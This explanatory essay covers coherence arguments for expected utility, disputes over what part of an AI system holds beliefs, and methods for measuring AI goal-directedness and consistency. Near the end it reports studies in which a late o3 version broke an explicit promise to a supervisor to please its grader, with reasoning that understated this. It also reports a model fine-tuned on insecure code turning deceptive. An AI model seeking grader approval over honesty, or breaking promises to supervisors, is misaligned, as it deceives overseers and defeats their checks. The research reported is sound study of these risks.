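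Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to choose something, because a preferential gap is different from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot will make you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

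### Trading down to a worse A

A money pump might show that gaps are a weakness. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between B and A−. It starts with A and knows that it will get two offers.

| Offer | It can keep | Or swap for | Its preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | None |
| Second | B | A− | None |

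If the agent accepts both swaps, it ends up with A−, although it could have kept A. Neither swap goes against its preferences at the time.

The agent also didn't have to make either swap. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A refuses A− and keeps B.

Thornley argues that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have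 turned down A for two worse options.

The policy depends on transitivity, which is open to challenge. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. Thornley must therefore find a plausible theory without that principle.

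### Gustafsson's defence of money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends money pumps against this kind of escape. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Two agents might each hold B and be able to swap it for A−, though one gave up A to get B and the other started with B. Under Thornley's policy, only the second may accept the swap, although both have the same preferences and face the same possible futures. If separability is true, this difference can't be rational.

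The dispute resembles the one about the farmer, in which Gauthier wanted past plans to count and his critics looked only at what an act could still change. But Thornley asks for less than Gauthier or McClennen. A resolute person drinks the toxin even though he would prefer not to, whereas Thornley's agent uses its history only when it has no preference between its options. Since the agent would otherwise pick arbitrarily, it seems reasonable for it to pick in a way that protects it from loss.

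Gustafsson has a stronger case against cyclic preferences. An agent with such preferences can escape the usual pump by looking ahead, but he describes one that works even on an agent with foresight. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and also prefers A− to B. It starts with A, and the offers come in this order:

1. It can pay a little to keep A for good, which gives it A−, or it can refuse and go on.
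2. It can swap A for B and stop, or refuse and go on.
3. It can swap A for C or keep A.

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, so it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, and it pays for A−. Had it refused every offer, it would have kept A without paying. Each choice follows from the agent's preferences, so a policy for cases where it has no preference can't help.

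This argument gives a capable agent good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but it doesn't establish every condition that expected utility theory requires. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining conditions assume that preferences are complete. Continuity requires that some gamble between a better and a worse option be as good as an option in between, and Gustafsson says he can find only something close to a money pump against agents who violate it.

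The title of Thornley's essay is also a little stronger than his argument. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proves a small theorem about an agent that sets a price on every switch between two states of the world. If nobody can take its money by leading it through a circle of switches, its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that this doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah grants that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. They agree about the mathematics and disagree mainly about what to call a coherence theorem.

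### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction of what engineers will build. Even if every money pump revealed a fault, an advanced system might still have that fault. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, argues that the drawbacks of removing every such weakness would probably outweigh the benefits.

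The gains from coherence are smaller than they look. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. A swindler can still lie to a perfectly coherent agent. Bales also points to companies, which survive in fierce competition although many of their boards decide by majority vote. On a board of three directors, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The hospital committee's inconsistent votes had a similar cause.

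Full coherence requires computing time, which bounded optimality takes into account. Suppose that making the warehouse robot's choices fully coherent would add 0.2 seconds to each decision, lowering its score by 0.1 points. If someone exploits an incoherence once in a thousand decisions and takes 3 points each time, the robot loses an average of 0.003 points per decision, so its best program leaves the incoherence in place. If this happened once in twenty decisions, the average loss would be 0.15 points and the extra computing time would be worthwhile.

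A machine that designs its own successor has a further reason not to remove a cycle from its preferences. Bales imagines a machine that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make its successor coherent, the machine might design it to prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original machine prefers C.

Bales therefore defends a weaker prediction, that pressure to make systems competent may push them towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it does not imply that any particular system will be coherent.

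### A label that fits everything

Shah has raised another difficulty, which remains even if the argument succeeds. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of what an agent does over its lifetime, and 0 to every other history. The agent then gets the highest possible score, even if all it did was walk into a wall.

Describing the options in more detail can also remove apparent cycles, as it did for the man who avoided his aunt. In Bales's example, an agent pays to swap an apple for a banana, then the banana for a carrot, then the carrot for the apple again. The agent may have valued each item most at the time it got it.

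Shah's point is compatible with Thornley's claim that no expected-utility formula fits an agent with incomplete preferences, because Shah's point is about what an agent actually does, and some function will always fit one course of behaviour. Thornley's claim covers everything the agent would be disposed to prefer, including how it would respond if someone added a dollar to the egg.

We therefore learn little about an agent's behaviour from the claim that it maximises expected utility unless we limit what the utility function may refer to. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, but then we again have to decide what is rational before applying the test. An engineer can often set a more definite limit because she knows what the machine is for. Suppose the utility function for the hospital's infusion pump may refer only to the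 level of the drug in the patient's blood, and utility is highest at the prescribed dose. The pump then fails the test if it lets the level swing when it could have held it steady.

Shah concludes that people who expect advanced AI to pursue goals in a dangerous way need a separate argument that it will have goals of the relevant kind. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this, but they have to draw on how people build and train these systems, not on coherence.

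## Judging today's AI systems

An infusion pump has a casing that marks where the machine ends, and its engineers can say what it is for. It is harder to say where a language model ends or what it is for. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that developers first train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Before we can call such a system irrational, we need to know which part of it we mean and whether that part has beliefs or goals.

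### One assistant, five bearers

Suppose the tired doctor's hospital buys Ward Helper, an assistant that runs on a language model. In the morning, a nurse tells it that a patient, Mr Osei, is allergic to penicillin, and it saves this in a file of notes. In the afternoon, a doctor opens a new conversation and asks what to give Mr Osei for a chest infection. The software that should fetch the notes fails, and Ward Helper recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The hospital also runs a second copy of the model to check prescriptions against the notes. This copy writes a warning in a log, but nobody has arranged for the doctor to see it.

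| Bearer | What it had to go on | Verdict on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | General medical knowledge, but nothing about Mr Osei | No clear fault, since it would advise against the drug if the allergy were in the text it received |
| The running instance that answered the doctor | The doctor's question | Reasonable, though it should perhaps have asked about allergies |
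| The character called Ward Helper | The doctor's question and what the nurse said | Irrational, because the nurse had told it about the allergy |
| The model with its tools and memory | The doctor's question and the saved note | Faulty, because it held the evidence and made no use of it |
| The team of two agents | All of this and the warning | Irrational as a group, though each agent made sensible use of what it received |

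An instance here is one run of the network on one conversation. The last row resembles the committee whose members were all consistent.

The staff will probably blame the character, because it is what they see. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that a user sees one name and one "I", while the reply may come from several calls to a model, plus retrieved memories, safety filters and hidden instructions from the company. The essay warns against inferring from a single voice that a single thing has a mind. The choice of what to blame also affects what the hospital should repair. Retraining the network would not have helped Mr Osei, because the record of his allergy never reached it.

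### What a user is talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers tries to identify the interlocutor in a conversation with a language model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his criteria in *Where is the Mind?*. The interlocutor should actually process what the user writes and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and form a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent and be the ones we attribute to it when we theorise about it.

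The trained network meets these criteria poorly because it is an abstract mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware also meets them poorly, because a computer in New York may produce one reply and a computer in Texas the next, while each handles many other conversations at the same time.

Chalmers therefore turns to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart. Machines around the world may store and update the cart, but the shopper still has one real cart that lasts from page to page. Companies sometimes switch models in the middle of a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation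 from the one before.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing in the system lasts through a conversation the way a mind does. He argues that only the written transcript and the similarity of the networks that read it connect one step of processing to the next, and he calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. As the network processes each token, it stores numerical records that later steps use. In one fairly small model, predicting a token after 100 earlier ones draws on 64,000 links to those records. Some of the records seem to work like intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began writing the line and steered the line towards that ending.

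If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words so far but not the records, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models literally means switching minds, and they prefer virtual instances to threads.

This dispute affects who can be accused of inconsistency. Suppose Ward Helper says at the start of a conversation that a dose is safe, the company switches models, and Ward Helper later says that the dose is dangerous. On the thread view, one thing has changed its opinion, as Frank the physicist did between breakfast and lunch, whereas on the virtual instance view, two things disagree, as the physicists at the conference did. Hedden would judge both cases the same way. The nurse and the doctor had separate conversations, so on either view they probably talked to different things, neither of which contradicted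 itself.

Characters may deserve more weight than this suggests. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable profile of behaviour that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with beliefs and values. In experiments they describe, a model trained to write insecure code became hostile and deceptive on subjects unrelated to code. Other researchers traced the change to a single direction in the network's internal activity, which they could turn up or down. Researchers have also found an internal signal of how much a model favours a task. For the usual helpful assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but for the hostile persona it is strong for the fraudulent email. If that is right, the question of what the network prefers may have no answer unless we specify which persona is active.

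Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also argue that characters are real, but place them in the exchange between the model and the user. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which two players keep their characters going by working out what each character thinks. On this account, a user who coaxes Ward Helper into a foolish opinion has helped create the character that holds it.

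Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single right answer for every purpose. When we judge rationality, it is sensible to choose a bearer that had access to the evidence we hold against it. We can hold the note about the allergy against the model together with its memory, but it would be unfair to hold it against an instance that never received the note.

### Whether the system believes or wants anything

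If nothing in Ward Helper has beliefs or goals, its advice can be wrong or dangerous but not irrational. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach this question through interpretationism, the kind of account Dennett gives of belief. Beckmann and Butlin explain that this means looking for something whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the network as a whole fails this test because it behaves so differently in different conversations.

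The same test helps us decide what the system wants. If we suppose that Ward Helper wants to help the doctor treat the patient, we can predict that it will suggest an antibiotic and will change its suggestion when it learns of an allergy. If we suppose instead that it wants only to predict tokens, because developers trained the network to do that, we can predict almost nothing about what it will recommend unless we already know which words are likely to come next.

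List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats this kind of success as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett's intentional stance treats it as what agency consists in. List compares it with gravity. Physicists explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, which is evidence that it really does. He holds that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
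- **Alternative possibilities:** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

In his view, only the system as a whole can meet these conditions. A computer does not gain free will by running a program, just as a person's brain, considered as an organ, does not have free will even though the person does.

One objection to the first condition is that a model's outputs may not reflect any stable inner states. The same model can give conflicting answers to different users, or when a question is reworded. Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots" because their outputs may just be statistically likely continuations of the inputs.

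List answers with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training may produce beliefs as a by-product. Training rewards a network only for good predictions, but an accurate picture of the world helps it predict text about the world. Whether training has produced beliefs is mostly a question for experiments. List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had internal representations of places and times that stayed the same when the wording of the prompt changed. He adds that describing a system as an algorithm does not rule out describing it as an agent, just as we can describe people as both agents and collections of cells.

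These replies show that some models have some stable inner states, but they don't answer much of the objection. A steady representation of where cities are is good evidence of beliefs about cities but no evidence of steady goals. Conflicting answers to different users are less of a problem if the bearer of the beliefs is an instance, because different instances gave them. But if the instance that answered the doctor would have recommended a different drug had he written "medicine" instead of "drug", it would be hard to say that the instance believed either drug was the best choice. The objection therefore has to be settled separately for each topic.

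Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find the case for inner representations stronger than the case for stable dispositions to act. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, conclude from what ChatGPT can do that it is a complete cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It treats people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots as some evidence that chatbots have them, but as much weaker evidence that chatbots are conscious.

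DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism gives mental states to too many machines. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't have these intentions. If they are right, Ward Helper never told anyone that amoxicillin was suitable, and its words could not contradict anything it had produced before. Doctors could still predict from those words which drug it would order, so a way to describe conflicts between its outputs would be useful.

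Memory and tools strengthen the case that an AI system has beliefs and goals. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, reserves "agent" for systems that have a lasting effect on their surroundings, pursue goals in several steps and keep track of the state of things between interactions. A basic chatbot doesn't meet these conditions, but an assistant that keeps notes and orders drugs could. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses programs that store sentences in a written memory and use a language model to decide what to do. It suggests that, for such a program, believing something most plausibly means having a sentence with that content in its memory.

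By that standard, Ward Helper believed throughout the afternoon that Mr Osei was allergic to penicillin, and acted against its own belief. That seems too harsh when it could not fetch the note. A sentence in a lost diary is a poor guide to what its owner believes now. The standard works better for notes that the program regularly consults.

Chalmers offers a way to assess AI systems while these disputes continue. A system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has one. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. As with beliefs, we can ask whether quasi-beliefs fit together and whether the available evidence supports them. Forcehimes would say that the answers are not judgments about rationality unless critical reasoning produced the states, but engineers could still use them to find faults. In *Propositional Interpretability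 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes that researchers work out a system's attitudes from its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

Some definitions of agency require an agent to be rational. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make rationality one of three criteria for agency, and describe artificial agents that always choose the option that scores best given their beliefs and preferences. They say that when such an agent behaves oddly, the cause is a mistaken belief, a wrong assumption or an unusual preference, never the way it makes decisions. This may be true of agents that engineers build to that design, but nobody built language models with separate components for beliefs and preferences. If we assume that a language model always chooses well given its beliefs and preferences, we can explain any mistake by inventing a strange preference,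 so we can never find the model irrational.

### Measuring goal-directedness

One way to limit such inventions is to measure how much a proposed goal helps to predict what a system does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues developed a method for this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Choose a possible goal, and write it as a utility function.
2. Describe a range of imaginary agents that pursue the goal more or less successfully but are otherwise as random as possible.
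3. Find the imaginary agent whose choices best match those of the real system.
4. Measure how much better this agent predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

Suppose that a mouse can smell whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and that both are equally likely. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best match is an imaginary agent that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this agent gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for a random guess. In bits, it is:

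0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.28

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always turned left would also score 0, because it would reach the cheese only half the time. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese does not help to predict which way it will turn.

The mouse that always turns left would get a perfect score if the proposed goal were "be on the left". This illustrates Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The method doesn't avoid this problem, but it makes people name the goals they are considering, so they can compare how well each one predicts behaviour.

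A further difficulty with language models is that a poor result may mean either that the model could not do the task or that it did not use the abilities it had. Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguished these two explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They used smaller subtasks to measure what each model could do, predicted from this how well it should do on the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance.

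Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks. Its measurements of the blocks are unreliable, so it should measure each one several times. Picking blocks at random gives a tower of 20 centimetres. Separate tests of how well the model measures, chooses and stacks blocks imply that it could reach 50 centimetres, but it measures each block only once and reaches 41. It has used (41 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 0.7 of its ability to do the task.

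Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting how current systems would score.

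A model that scores below 1 had suitable means to the goal that the researchers gave it and did not use them. This is a failure of instrumental rationality only if the model had that goal. If it also had the goal of finishing quickly, measuring each block once might have been a good compromise between speed and the height of the tower.

### Whether its preferences fit together

If a model has several goals, we can ask whether it ranks outcomes consistently. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence or two. They then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices, and found a better fit in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes they checked produced circular preferences. A model that guessed would produce them 25% of the time,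 because two of the eight possible ways to choose between each pair in a set of three are circular.

The models therefore weren't answering at random. But the researchers asked each question separately, so on the virtual instance view, no bearer made more than one choice. The consistency must come from something the instances share, such as the network or its usual persona.

It is also unclear how much the answers reveal about preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values models express in surveys can shift with the format of the question, even though the format should make no difference. A model could rank outcomes consistently within each format but differently between formats. The utility function would then describe how the model answers one kind of question, and we could not rely on it to predict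 what the model would do as an agent.

Forcing a model to choose also hides any preferential gaps, like the one Thornley's agent had between the egg and the album. The model has to name one of the outcomes, and a researcher who records the answer as a preference has assumed the model's preferences are complete. Researchers could instead let the model decline to choose, then improve one of the outcomes slightly and ask again. If the model still declined, that would be a sign of a gap.

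### One good answer and a reliable disposition

A model can give a good answer without having a good habit, just as the second doctor was right about the virus by luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for the habit by repeating easy questions. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

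Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 recent models six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right every time if it answered all four questions in a family four times each. The average for the same five models was 86%.

Scores were certain to fall somewhat when a model had to be right on all 16 tries, because each extra try is another chance to fail. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, was right on 96.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were independent, it would have been right four times in a row on 88% of questions, but it was right four times in a row on 95.6%.

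The mistakes did not spread to similar questions in the same way. Gemini 4 Neon answered 95.6% of the questions correctly. If its success on each question in a family were independent of its success on the others, it would get every question right in about 84% of families, and it did so in 85.8%. So a model's failure on one question was only weak evidence that it would fail on a near copy. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of the question and made few mistakes on the other three. This makes it hard to say that a model simply has or lacks the ability to reason about space, because its dispositions seem to depend on details that a person would hardly notice.

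These figures don't show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed and that at least three out of four people had solved, which favours people. Even so, individual human answers to the original question in each family were right only 91% of the time. Nobody asked the same person the same question repeatedly, so the 86% has no human equivalent.

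Not every wrong answer is irrational. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. Someone who reasons well from a mistaken impression need not be irrational, and the same should hold for a model. Other mistakes are more like the tired doctor's. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false assumption, even though a detail in the question should have changed the answer. The clearest lapses came mostly from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132 cases where a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, it worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

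The results also depend on what is being tested. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning before answering, its score for whole families rose from 63% to 81%, so anyone judging the network has to state how much reasoning it did. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63%, partly because 1.6% of its tries ended in a refusal, which Kelly and colleagues define as a response the provider blocked on safety grounds. If those tries counted as correct, the score would be 67%. Someone judging the service that customers use should count refusals as failures, but someone judging how well the network reasons has grounds to leave them out, because a blocked reply does not show that the reasoning was bad.

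### Which goal the conduct serves

Even when a model is perfectly reliable, we may be unsure whether it is behaving rationally, because we may be wrong about its goal. Much of a model's later training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn the goal they intend, but it might instead learn the goal of getting the grader's approval. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

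In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training, before any safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

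The table compares the results with what a model would do if it perfectly pursued one of four simple goals.

| | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing and the leaders prefer honesty | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: please the grader | 100% | 0% |
| Goal: please OpenAI's leaders | 0% | 100% |
| Goal: keep promises | 0% | 0% |
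| Goal: finish the task | 100% | 100% |
| Observed, late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |
| Observed, earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |

The late version behaves much like a model that wants to please the grader. The earlier version also leaned towards the grader, but it does not fit any of the four goals well. Changing what the models believed about the grader and the leaders changed what they did, which is the kind of evidence List's condition of causal control requires.

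Whether we judge the late version to be instrumentally rational depends on the goal we attribute to it. If its goal was to do what OpenAI's leaders prefer, we would have to call it irrational nearly every time, because it broke the promise when they preferred honesty and kept it when they preferred finishing. If its goal was to get the grader's approval, it nearly always chose a suitable means. The second description is much better supported, since it explains both results with one goal.

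This conclusion is less open to Shah's objection than most claims about a model's goals. Højmark and colleagues had the grader and the leaders in mind before they saw the results, rather than searching afterwards for a utility function that happened to fit, and each goal implied a prediction that could have proved false.

However, the test does not show why the model wanted approval. It may have wanted approval for its own sake, or to avoid further changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of input, because the same model may think about graders in a coding task but not in an ordinary chat. So even the desire to please the grader should be attributed to late o3 on certain kinds of input, rather than to the network as a whole.

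Reading a model's written reasoning would not have been enough to find the goal. In other tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

If Ward Helper gave bad advice because it reasoned badly about what would help patients, its developers could try to improve its reasoning. But if it gave the same advice because it expected a grader to like it, better reasoning would make it better at pleasing graders without making patients any safer.
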